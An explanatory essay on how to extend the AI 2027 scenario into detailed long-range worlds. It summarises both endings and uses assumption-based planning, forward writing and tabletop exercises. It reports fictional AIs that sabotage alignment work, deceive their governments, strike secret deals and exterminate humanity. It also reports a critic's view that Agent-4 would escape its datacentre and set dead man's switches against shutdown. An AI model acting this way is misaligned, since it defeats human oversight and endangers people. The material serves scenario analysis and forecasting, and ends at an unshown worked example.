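# Extending near-term AI scenarios into detailed long-range worlds

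## AI 2027, its two endings, and where the detail runs out

A near-term AI scenario is a dated, concrete story of how AI might develop over the next few years. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's text to make it readable. The story moves period by period from mid-2025 towards superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Shortly before that point, it splits into two endings. Both cover the years after superintelligence in a few paragraphs, so anyone who wants a detailed picture of the 2030s or 2040s has to extend the scenario themselves.

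A scenario follows one path, while a probability forecast spreads belief over many outcomes, giving one chance to human-level AI in 2027, another to 2028, and so on. AI 2027 follows something like its authors' mode, the single course they thought most likely, and Kokotajlo and Lifland add in the notes that their median dates were somewhat later. Even the most likely year can be improbable. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance (an invented figure) and every other year less has 2027 as the mode, but still thinks there is an 85% chance that the year is wrong.

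*AI 2027* aims to be accurate and is not a plan. Its writers hope that what it describes does not happen, and they disown many of the choices its characters make, including choices in the happier ending. The same group did write a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group offered it as a proposal and put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

A scenario's branch point is the event where it splits into alternative continuations. An ending is one of those continuations, including the state of the world where it stops. Someone could build a long-range world model from an ending by explicitly describing a society in a later year, such as 2045, and the rules by which it got there. (AI researchers also use "world model" in a separate sense, for what a neural network has learned about its surroundings.) The rules are the hard part. If a world model has people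 living on Mars in 2045, it also needs the growth rate, the starting point and the political decisions that put them there.

### The shared story

In AI 2027, two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China, race to develop AI. OpenBrain focuses on AIs that do AI research, since whoever automates research first should outpace everyone else. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI help. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it in February. In March, OpenBrain deploys 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and fully automates coding. By June, the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. In September, it develops Agent-4, each copy of which is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies running at about fifty times human thinking speed, a year of progress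 now takes a week.

Agent-4 is not aligned, meaning that it does not pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check, so *AI 2027* supposes that it ends up with drives towards research and influence and treats the company's written rules as an annoyance. OpenBrain's safety team finds hints of this but no proof. For instance, adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that the model had been sabotaging the work. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

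The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so two people changing their votes make the difference between the end of humanity and the settlement of the solar system. The summary in AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers* loosely places the fork at the discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned, which is slightly too early for someone extending the story. The discovery, the leak and the committee are part of both endings, so a later world can build on them whichever way the vote goes.

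### The race ending

OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs and carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising powerful members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. AI 2027 judges that this was probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control.

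From there the story moves by years. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, people lose their jobs but don't much mind, and the United States and China, each urged on by its own AI, build special economic zones full of new factories. The zones start a robot economy, in which machines build most of the machines needed for further production. By the end of the year it produces a million robots a month. If it ran entirely on its own, it would double in size about every year, and trade with the human economy shortens that doubling time.

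In AI 2027's race ending, the United States and China stop their arms race in 2029 by replacing both countries' AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It carries out a bargain that the two misaligned AIs struck, though the public believes its purpose is everyone's flourishing. Humans realise that they are obsolete and live on a luxurious basic income, with most diseases curable and the Dow Jones above one million. By early 2030 factories have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, drones hunt down the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the data.

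About 170 words remain, and the only date in them is 2035. By then, trillions of tons of planetary material have become rings of satellites around the sun, and datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders have reshaped the Earth's surface. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like settings and excitedly approve everything they see on their screens. AI 2027 then gives the distances to the nearest star and to the edge of the galaxy, and ends by predicting a glorious future for civilisation without humans.

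### The slowdown ending

Here the monthly entries go on for eleven months longer. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 had been using to coordinate. When the alignment team questions the copies in isolation, their answers contradict one another, and the company shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without somebody noticing. To protect the American lead, the President effectively closes the five trailing AI projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. Safer-2, in January 2028, is aligned as well as readable. Safer-4, in April, is superintelligent, and by then the case for trusting it rests on tests and arguments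 written mostly by AIs.

DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. In July it offers Safer-4 a deal without its government's knowledge. Safer-4 would get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. For a few percent more, DeepCent-2 would also let the Americans replace the Chinese government. Consensus-1 appears in this ending too, to enforce the deal under cover of a public peace treaty. Safer-4 reports all this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing the cover story. The American Vice President wins the November election, and the monthly entries stop.

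The entry for 2029 describes fusion power, cures for many diseases, and the end of poverty even in developing countries, but inequality soars. Some people do makeshift government jobs and others live on a basic income. Many settle into consumption, and some turn to religion. A superintelligent surveillance system mostly targets real crime. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup, which the AIs on both sides had been planning for years, and elections follow. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously controlled by the United States. The story ends as people settle the solar system and prepare to go further, but it gives no date for this.

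The slowdown ending leaves open who rules. In a box after the last entry, AI 2027 sketches two answers. The Oversight Committee might let control over the AIs pass to Congress and perhaps back to the public, or it might keep control, in which case it could probably hold power indefinitely. The authors find both plausible and think the committee's members would know by 2030 which it was, even if outsiders did not. Anyone extending the slowdown ending therefore has to settle this second branch point before writing about 2031.

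### How the detail thins out

The approximate word totals below were counted by hand from the main text, excluding boxes, charts and notes. The two versions share everything up to the vote, including about 4,840 of the words for 2027.

| Story year | Race: entries | Race: words | Slowdown: entries | Slowdown: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 980 | 2 | 980 |
| 2026 | 3 | 920 | 3 | 920 |
| 2027 | 12 (monthly) | 6,530 | 12 (monthly) | 6,340 |
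| 2028 | 1 | 610 | 11 (monthly) | 3,000 |
| 2029 | 1 | 450 | 1 | 380 |
| 2030 | 1 | 170 | 1 | 100 |
| After 2030 | none of its own | 170 | none of its own | 65 |

Two thirds of the race version covers 2027, at about 540 words a month. Coverage falls to 14 words a month for 2030 and averages about three for 2031 to 2035. In the slowdown version, about 550 of the nearly 11,800 words cover everything after November 2028. The boxes add a little, mainly on how fast a robot economy might grow and what happens to the committee, but not enough to even out the coverage.

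The authors' confidence drops earlier than the level of detail in the table. AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because up to that point it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. In 2027, AI begins to speed up AI research, and the trends are no longer straight. So 2027, by far the most detailed year, rests on much weaker evidence.

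In AI 2027, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027. The scenario presents this pace as roughly a median guess and treats a change up to about five times slower or faster as plausible. Taken literally, that means the twelve months could be ten weeks or five years. At the slow end, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2031, and if the later events kept their spacing, the takeover would move from mid-2030 to mid-2034. Any date in a world built on this ending is therefore uncertain by several years, even before the builder adds further guesses.

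By October 2027 the characters who matter most are AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields. *AI 2027* compares guessing their strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. One can at least predict that the better player will win, and the scenario could have said only that the AI finds some way to win. Its authors thought this would lose much of the value of the exercise, so they wrote out moves they did not claim to foresee. For the years after the takeover, the chess comparison if anything understates the difficulty. The rules of chess settle what the stronger player is trying to do, whereas what Consensus-1 does with a solar system depends on goals that the authors had to make up. In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe Agent-4's goals as a "complicated kludgy mess" and say they left out how the Chinese AI's drives might differ because it did not seem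 important. That may be right for a story that ends in 2035, but those differences could be most of the content of a description of 2045.

AI 2027 says in another note that the 2029 society in its slowdown ending, with its basic income and phone advisers, is not meant as the long-run state of affairs, and that much more dramatic change is expected by 2035 or so. Carrying that society forward unchanged to 2045 would therefore misread the scenario. AI 2027 also lists decisions that someone would have to make but the story skips: who owns resources in space, what rights digital minds have, whether people may upload their brains and copy themselves, whether they may use AI to convert their neighbours, and what a government may keep secret permanently.

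### Who wants the later years

AI 2027 invited readers to continue or correct its story, branching off wherever it first seemed to go wrong, with prizes planned for the best alternatives. People with reason to extend the scenario past 2030 want rather different things from the extension.

Policy planners need to know where a decision made now leads. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, arguing that the move to superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a year, with a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Planners will find it hard to judge a decade-long policy against a scenario that covers most of that decade in a paragraph. European planners also have *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI hits technical limits, smaller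 and cheaper models spread from 2027, and by 2029 the open question is whether a slower, decentralised technology brings resilience and trust. Planners also need to see the world that follows such a plateau, which no extension of *AI 2027* will provide.

Long-term investors such as pension funds may hold a power line for thirty years. They can learn from the slowdown ending that people with the right AI investments pull far ahead in 2029, but not whether a share bought in 2026 still entitles its owner to anything under a world government. Novelists and game designers need details that a policy paper can skip, such as what people do all morning and where someone who has been wronged goes for redress. Game designers also need numbers, because players will test them until they find a flaw.

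Other people write about the 2030s to test whether an ending holds together. AI 2027 makes a similar case for its own method: writing out a complete scenario made its writers notice questions and connections they had missed. The slowdown ending is an easy place to start. DeepCent-2, which regards the Chinese population as an impediment, has a claim to some of the resources in space under a treaty whose enforcer will not follow later orders that contradict it. Human settlers are also heading into space, and the story stops before they meet DeepCent-2.

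## Finding the assumptions the endings leave unstated

*AI 2027* states in one sentence that, in its slowdown ending, basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty by 2029, even in developing countries. A writer describing the same countries in 2045 has to know who pays for the aid, why they are still paying sixteen years later, and whether the receiving governments pass it on. *AI 2027* answers none of these questions, so the writer will guess, quite possibly without noticing.

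Military planners have a method for finding guesses of this kind. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for a US Army exercise that looked thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending trends, which gave it believable future worlds with a clear path from the present, but trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain. RAND's researchers started instead with the assumptions behind existing plans, which planners could know.

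In assumption-based planning, an assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. It is important if the plan would have to change significantly if it proved false. James Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls such assumptions load-bearing. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. Planners worry most about assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For each of these, they name a signpost, an event or threshold that shows the assumption has broken or is dangerously weak. They also look for ways to keep it from failing (shaping actions) and ways to prepare in case it fails anyway (hedging actions).

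Dewar's running example is a romantic dinner. The host books a table on the patio and watches the weather forecast, but never wonders whether the guest eats seafood. Professional planners make the same kind of mistake. In late 2000 Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue indefinitely. He was surprised, then agreed that a couple of downturns were worth thinking about. The market turned before the company had properly considered them.

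### Using the method on a story

The method was designed for plans, so it needs some adjusting for scenarios. Shaping actions drop out, because a reader of *AI 2027* can do nothing to make its treaty hold. Hedging actions survive in a different form. Dewar and colleagues recommend finding them by inventing and exploring a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed. The Army used that world to decide what to do now, but the world itself is the goal for someone extending a scenario.

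The procedure has four steps. The writer first takes a statement about the end state and asks what must be true for it to hold. For each of these assumptions, the writer then works out how much of the world would have to change if it were false, and asks whether anything plausible could make it false before the date of the later world. The last step is to name something that people living in that world would see if the assumption were failing.

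For the sentence about poverty to hold in 2045, machines must produce enough for everyone. Governments must be able to collect some of that output, and *AI 2027* forecasts that almost all public revenue will come from taxing or nationalising the AI companies, much as a poor country with giant oil fields might depend on oil revenue. Whoever controls that revenue must want to send part of it abroad every year, and the governments that receive it must pass it on. Rents must also not rise enough to cancel out the payments. They could, since in the same entry some scarce goods, such as Manhattan penthouses, become even harder for the average person to afford.

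The whole ending would fail if production fell short, so that assumption is load-bearing. It isn't very vulnerable, because a shortfall is hard to believe when robots are building robots. Rents are quite likely to rise, but that would make people poorer without changing much else. The assumption that donors will keep paying is both load-bearing and vulnerable, because they don't need the recipients' labour and may not need their minerals for long. Four American presidential elections also fall between 2029 and 2045, though elections may no longer decide anything. A good signpost is the first year in which payments abroad grow more slowly than the basic income at home. A writer building this world has to include that year, perhaps around 2033, so that readers can see what caused the outcome in 2045.

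Some assumptions that were safe become vulnerable when a scenario is extended to a later date. *AI 2027* discusses a treaty under which both countries switch off their AI chips. A hidden cluster with 5% of the former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. *AI 2027* describes this as tolerable in the short run, but says that in the long run the treaty would probably favour whichever side is better at smuggling. An extension to 2045 covers enough time for that problem to matter.

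Dewar and colleagues also warn that the method reveals less when a plan is still tentative, because the planners have not yet made the hard trade-offs that expose their assumptions. The last entries of the slowdown ending are extremely tentative. For these, it helps to follow one ordinary person through the imagined society, from birth and school to illness, quarrels with neighbours, old age and inheritance, and to write down every point where the story gives no information. This is how lifespan and family size, which a sentence-by-sentence reading would miss, got into the table below.

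### Ten assumptions in the two endings

The third column separates what *AI 2027* states from what it only implies or omits. The alternatives are examples, and other reasonable ones exist.

| Assumption | Passage it rests on | Treatment in the text | A reasonable alternative | What 2040 might look like under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, once achieved, lasts through all later AIs | Slowdown, January–April 2028: each Safer model helps to oversee the next. By 2029 people consult "Safer-∞" | Implied | Each generation drifts a little, and the tests, which AIs write, drift with it | People are healthy and comfortable, but their advisers talk them out of anything that would slow construction. Nobody knows when this began |
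| Nobody can evade the treaty that the new chips enforce | Slowdown, July–August 2028 | Stated, with reasons | One side hides a small datacentre, and better algorithms make it dangerous ten years later | Owners of large computers need a licence, and a discovery in a disused mine sets off a crisis |
| A small committee keeps control of the AIs without a coup | Slowdown, September 2028, and the box on who rules | Implied until 2030, then left open | One faction removes the others in 2029 and goes on holding elections | Voters choose between parties that agree on everything the faction cares about |
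| Other countries stay passive | Slowdown, early 2028: Russia hints at countermeasures and Europe complains. Around 2030, countries join a world government | Stated, with little explanation | A nuclear power refuses to join and bargains for its own advanced chips | Rival blocs run AIs of different ages, trade under guard and argue over the seabed and the Moon |
| Someone buys, or receives, what the robots make | Slowdown, 2029: taxes on AI companies support the public. Race, 2028: most new capacity builds more capacity | Implied | Owners keep reinvesting, and the basic income stays at its 2029 level | Factories are one another's best customers. Most people live as they did in 2029 beside an industry that has far outgrown them |
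| Displaced workers accept the change | Both endings, 2028: people are happy to give up their jobs | Stated | The voters who wanted AI stopped in March 2028 stay organised | The law reserves teaching and policing for humans, and some towns ban robots |
| New technology spreads without long regulatory or social delay | Both endings, 2028: special economic zones waive red tape. Slowdown, 2029: fusion power and flying cars | Stated | Factories change within years, but hospitals, courts and schools take decades | Energy is nearly free, while a human doctor signs every prescription and a human judge hears every case |
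| Lifespan and family size need no attention | Both endings: cures for many or most diseases, with nothing about ageing or births | Passed over | A treatment for ageing arrives in the early 2030s, and free time raises birth rates in some places | People in their nineties keep their houses and their jobs in government, and their grandchildren wait for both |
| People can trust the adviser on their phone | Slowdown, 2029: it tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics" | Stated, with the topics left out | Churches, parties and governments obtain advisers that favour their own views | Neighbours disagree about what happened in 2028, and children inherit their parents' adviser |
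| A misaligned AI has no use for living humans | Race, mid-2030 | Stated | Consensus-1 finds people cheap to keep once they are docile | Billions live in managed settlements, well entertained and unable to leave |

One way to judge how much depends on an assumption is to remove it and count how many others fail. Without lasting alignment, the committee no longer controls anything, the basic income continues only as long as the AIs want it to, and the advice on people's phones is worthless. If workers were angry, politics and daily life would change, but the factories would keep running. Assumptions about lifespan matter little in 2031 but a great deal by 2045, when a billionaire who was 75 in 2029 is either long dead or still a billionaire at 91.

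Alignment is also the assumption with the worst signposts. Dewar and colleagues require that a signpost be unambiguous and not the result of an attempt to mislead. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, public trust grows with every week that passes without treachery, while Consensus-1 waits because waiting improves its odds. 2029 in that ending would look a lot like 2029 in the slowdown ending to the people living through it. Only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal instead of telling anyone. A writer who wants alignment to fail slowly in the 2030s therefore needs a warning that does not depend on AI reports, such as people noticing that every large public decision for ten years has gone the way the AIs recommended.

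The treaty has a better defence. A country that breaks it when its chip replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs treaty-compliant AIs, as well as everything its rival has. This strongly deters an open breach. It is a weaker deterrent against a secret cluster, which *AI 2027* dismisses because computing power limits AI research and small sites cannot compete with large ones. By 2040, though, a small site might be able to do what took a large one in 2028, and the treaty would have to stop such sites from becoming a threat. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a real draft treaty to restrict superintelligence, has a similar weakness. It says verification should be straightforward for large datacentres, which intelligence agencies probably already know about. For smaller ones, it suggests international oversight while each country gathers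 up its own chips.

The story already contains a signpost for the committee. In November 2027, the members agree that they, their staff and their AI assistants can all read the logs of every model interaction, so that nobody can plot with superintelligent help. The first proposal to exempt some conversations from the shared log, perhaps for national security, would be a clear warning.

Scott Alexander admits in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario is "pretty vague on social changes after the singularity", partly because those changes depend on which technologies arrive and when. He lists lie detectors, superhuman forecasting, AI persuasion, negotiation between AIs, and drugs or implants that raise human intelligence. A builder would do well to decide which of these exist, and from what date, before describing any institutions, since one choice can change several rows of the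 table. If reliable lie detectors for humans exist by 2030, committee members can prove to one another that they are not planning a coup, and inspectors can use one to question a head of government about hidden datacentres. But each country would need to trust the device, and Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that China would not trust a lie detector built by American AIs.

### Is the slowdown ending too lucky?

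Dewar suggests showing outsiders a list of assumptions, with a note that these are all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of. A fresh reader often adds an obvious one the planners missed. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research group known for its warnings about superintelligence), has done something similar for *AI 2027*. He admires the scenario and agrees with most of the race ending, which he considers the only realistic one of the two. He thinks the slowdown ending depends on wildly optimistic miracles and is best read as an exercise in hope.

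Harms's most interesting objection concerns Agent-4. *AI 2027* supposes that the model does not try to escape its datacentre, because the company trusts it and it has nothing to gain by escaping. Harms replies that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might vote to shut it down. He therefore expects it to escape as a precaution and to set up dead man's switches that go off if the company tries to shut it down. He also doubts that heads of government would respond to the evidence as they do in the story. They are used to managing people, so he expects them to ask for closer supervision rather than a fundamentally different kind of mind. He thinks a country that rolled back its models would be overtaken, and that if both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models to a third. He also finds the calm, fair election of 2028 hard to believe.

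*AI 2027* concedes much of this, saying that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and that people muddle through by luck, rude awakenings, hard work and virtuous people winning power struggles. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that this ending was the more difficult one to write, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. They also say that it is not a recommendation. Both sides agree that the ending needs luck, but they disagree about how much, which is hard to settle without a probability for each step.

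Dewar warns that planning can bring in new assumptions. A company that answers a competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way may come to depend on punctual equipment deliveries and three years of stable interest rates, neither of which mattered before. Adding an event to a story to avoid a bad outcome has the same effect. Merging the American AI projects protects the lead over China, but it also puts control of superintelligence in the hands of a couple of dozen people at most. The chip treaty prevents a war, but it also gives hard power to an AI whose first duty outranks any order that people might give it later. Anyone extending an ending is likely to find other large assumptions where similar events were added.

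Most of Harms's objections are about how the world gets from October 2027 to 2029. Someone who takes the ending as given can set most of those aside, but some still matter later. If copies of Agent-4 escaped before the shutdown, they have presumably survived undetected until 2040. Any laboratory that moved abroad to avoid the slowdown is presumably still around too. Harms also doubts that a superintelligence would need a bioweapon against humanity. He expects it to domesticate people, or else to tell them to kill themselves or have ordinary robots kill them where necessary. Domestication is the alternative in the last row of the table, and it would leave people alive in an extension of the race ending.

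In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a continuation that neither ending covers. They conclude from private conversations that most people at the leading AI companies do not expect to slow down at all. These people have in mind something like the race ending, except that the AI turns out to be aligned. A world built on that version would have living humans and the robot economy of the race ending, but none of the institutions that the slowdown produced.

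### Do new technologies spread in years or decades?

Other critics dispute the assumption of fast adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work, which is usually the slowest part. Factory owners who first bought electric motors gained little until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

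The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded the same year with the post *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Alexander had already explained the scenario's speed in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He writes that sceptics picture a slow loop in which AI gets slightly smarter, automates slightly more of the economy, including the chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get smarter again. In *AI 2027* the AIs mostly skip this loop. They become superintelligent in about a year by using existing chips better, and only then turn to the outside world, which has hardly changed.

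Alexander supports the first part by saying that better algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020. The sceptics answer that testing new algorithms also takes computing power. He replies that thinking faster must help even with a fixed number of chips, and that the AI researchers his group surveyed mostly said abundant AI help would speed up their work somewhat. That survey answer is weak support for a one-year takeoff, though the argument in the scenario is that small gains compound.

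For the second part he points to Willow Run, the factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years later it was producing a bomber an hour. The project had nearly unlimited money, government support, talented managers and an existing car company to draw on. Alexander expects superintelligences to get all of these. He argues that investors would probably fund them, that OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined, and that no government would hold back its own AIs while China's raced ahead. *AI 2027* then has them do in one year what took wartime planners three. Alexander admits he is sceptical of this last step, although he says he can object only on "vague heuristics".

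Willow Run is good evidence about production but weak evidence about adoption, because its bombers had one customer, who wanted as many as possible and did not need to reorganise a school or a court to use them. *AI 2027* makes some allowance for slow adoption. In its race ending, new medicines pass through the American drug regulator at unprecedented speed, which the text still calls "excruciatingly slow". The argument about China also weakens as the slowdown ending goes on. From August 2028 the treaty is easing tensions and the arms buildup is slowing, so governments lose their strongest reason to approve new technology quickly just as it reaches ordinary life. Nothing in the ending rules out regulators, professional bodies and nervous parents reasserting themselves in 2029.

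Later in 2025 the two camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, roughly an AI as capable and adaptable as a person in all domains. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. They consider alignment unsolved and think AIs should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. Both camps want AI companies to be more transparent and governments to be better able to follow what the companies are doing.

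This moves much of the disagreement to whether strong AGI arrives soon. An extension of either ending already assumes it does, so the builder cannot simply reuse the decades that electricity took to spread. Superintelligence does not remove every delay, though, because some come from people who are in no hurry. A sensible compromise is to give each part of society its own lag, short for factories in the special zones and long wherever somebody has to consent. In such a 2040, robots might build a power station in a month while the courts still take a year to settle a disputed will.

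## Writing forward one period at a time

Once a writer has found the assumptions in an ending and decided how quickly each part of society changes, there are still ten or fifteen years to fill. Forward writing fills them one period at a time. The writer starts with a state table, which lists the main facts and quantities of the imagined world at one date, and works out what each actor would do next, given what it wants and what it is in a position to know. Some of these actions will conflict, as when Congress wants control of the AIs and the committee wants to keep it. It is better to settle such conflicts by checking who has the votes, the robots and the allies than by asking which outcome would make a better chapter. The writer then records the results in a new table for a later date and starts the next period from that one.

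Eventually, an event will need a cause that is missing from an earlier period. The writer then has to do the tedious work of going back, correcting that period and rewriting everything after it. Patching the later period is quicker, but it leaves the story with two versions of its past.

### Many drafts and some role-play

*AI 2027* was written this way. Its writers started from the present day, wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the story and started over many times until they had a version they found plausible. A small chart in the margin of each chapter serves as a partial state table. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and this process led to the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, which means they steered the story towards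 the ending where humans survive, the one most people would rather extend.

Rewriting a scenario takes work. According to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AIs doing AI research make progress take off, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The story kept the 2027 date, partly because that was still the year he thought most likely and partly because the date "would be annoying to change". A world with ten linked facts and three earlier periods is much harder to change, so it helps to keep early drafts short.

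According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the text, and the writers also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of different participants. In a tabletop exercise, people play the roles of governments, companies or AIs and decide their moves. Typically, an organiser describes the situation, the players announce what they do, and the organiser decides the results and moves on to the next period. This is a form of forward writing in which a different person decides what each actor does.

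The group has now run its exercise more than thirty times. Each session takes four hours and has eight to fourteen players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. Play starts in April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen it and is running its own copy. The organisers start there because they think it is the last point in the scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

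The games all start from the same position but go in very different directions. Most end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Every game includes cyberattacks. In some, governments fail to pay attention and the leading company ends up with the power. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate into a third world war. Neither ending of *AI 2027* contains an invasion or a world war, so someone who knew only the published text would underestimate the range of outcomes that could follow from its premises.

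The main benefit of a role-playing exercise is that players act on their own initiative. An author who plays every side tends to leave the minor characters idle until the plot needs them, but someone who has spent three hours playing China will act without being prompted. Players also expose gaps in the setting, because they ask what they own and whom they can call, and somebody has to answer.

A builder cannot get probabilities from the games, because thirty runs with the same opening and the same organisers are not independent. The players also know that nobody will die, and someone playing a superintelligence can only make moves that a human can think of. A four-hour game covering two years would give each month only ten minutes, which is enough to come up with a surprising move but not to check whether factories could have supplied what it required. Since play starts in 2027, the existing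 games offer little evidence about 2035. A builder could instead start a game in 2030 and use the state table to brief the players.

### Other scenarios written forwards

Kokotajlo had used the method before, in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which he wrote for a workshop. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most authors do. He found this hard. He had to make things up to get enough detail, and he often kept an event that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better. Alexander judged that the result held up well, with some misses.

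He meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia", and posted the first five years to get comments that would help him write the rest, but he never published the rest. In a later comment under the post, he said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he found this difficult and confusing to write. OpenAI then hired him, which, according to Alexander, limited what he could say in public.

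The same comment has a useful warning for anyone drawing up a state table, which can look ordinary even when its events point to drastic change soon after. Kokotajlo thought that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had found his story about right, without noticing that its events, in real life, would be strong evidence that something drastic was about to follow. In the story's 2026, AI had not yet sped up world economic growth, and most people were chatting to their assistants about shorts and toothpaste.

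Two other scenarios reach well into the 2030s. Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) over three Sundays. *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, by the blogger L Rudolf L, came out shortly before *AI 2027*, and AI Futures Project lists it among the alternative scenarios good enough to win its $2,500 prize.

| Scenario | Length of steps | Last period with its own account | Kind of detail |
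|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A few months, then one month, then one year | 2030 | AI research, security and high politics |
| *What 2026 looks like* | One year | 2026 | Technology, propaganda and chatbots, with few figures |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | Half a year until 2032, then irregular | Late 2035 | Revenues, chips, robots and jobs |
| *A History of the Future* | Several years, arranged by theme | 2040 | Work, law, class and the fate of different countries |

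Dean's summary groups the years into eras, such as "The 10% AI Economy" for 2030 to 2032, but the story moves in half-years. He explains that he first projected a few trends naively over the next three to ten years or more, starting with AI revenue and training compute, and marked the milestones on a whiteboard. Then he guessed what AI could do at each date, added side plots on robots and Chinese chipmaking, and repeated these steps until the story reached the point where AIs had fully automated coding. That happens in January 2033, almost six years later than in *AI 2027*. The story then splits into a fast and a slow version.

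Dean's scenario therefore includes a period in the early 2030s, absent from *AI 2027*, when AI is very capable and humans are still in charge. By late 2032, AI companies take in over $10 trillion a year, about 5% of world output, and AI does around half of the paid work people did in 2024. American unemployment is 10%. China has 200 million robots costing about $2,000 each, while the United States has 40 million at about $10,000 each, and a tenth of them work in people's homes. The American president wins re-election after making it harder to replace staff with AI and restricting some AI relationship apps. These details are guesses, but critics can dispute each one separately.

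For the years after superintelligence, where a long-range world begins, Dean advises writing the endings free-form. Unfortunately, he found this the hardest part and considers his own endings the weakest part of the story.

*A History of the Future* is more help there, because it covers the whole of the 2030s and is mainly about how people live. In its early 2030s, office workers in rich countries still go to work, hold meetings and approve decisions that AIs have made, because firing them causes more trouble than it saves. In 2033 the United States passes a law that stops robotics companies from selling services directly to consumers. Local people have to buy the robots with government loans and hold a licence for their district. A man in Prescott, Arizona, who owns ten plumbing robots counts as a small-business owner, although the robots do the plumbing and an AI does the accounts. People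 compete for licences by making friends on the licensing board, and some plan to make their living by marrying into a family that holds one.

This scenario also describes other countries in far more detail than *AI 2027*, which gives them only a few sentences. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks. The Chinese Communist Party commits to keeping at least a billion Han Chinese alive, with a minimum standard of living and the right to have children. In 2037 the United States and China fire weapons at each other's unmanned factories on Mars, and their AI diplomats divide the solar system while the weapons are still on their way. By 2040 humans still nominally own a great deal but make almost no decisions. Someone extending the slowdown ending could not simply copy these institutions, because the two superpowers in this scenario are still rivals in the 2030s. They could,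 however, ask whether something similar to each one would arise.

### A worked example

The table below extends the slowdown ending from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035 in two steps. It illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The 2030 entries follow *AI 2027* except where marked as invented, and all later entries are invented. The robot figures are based on one doubling a year.

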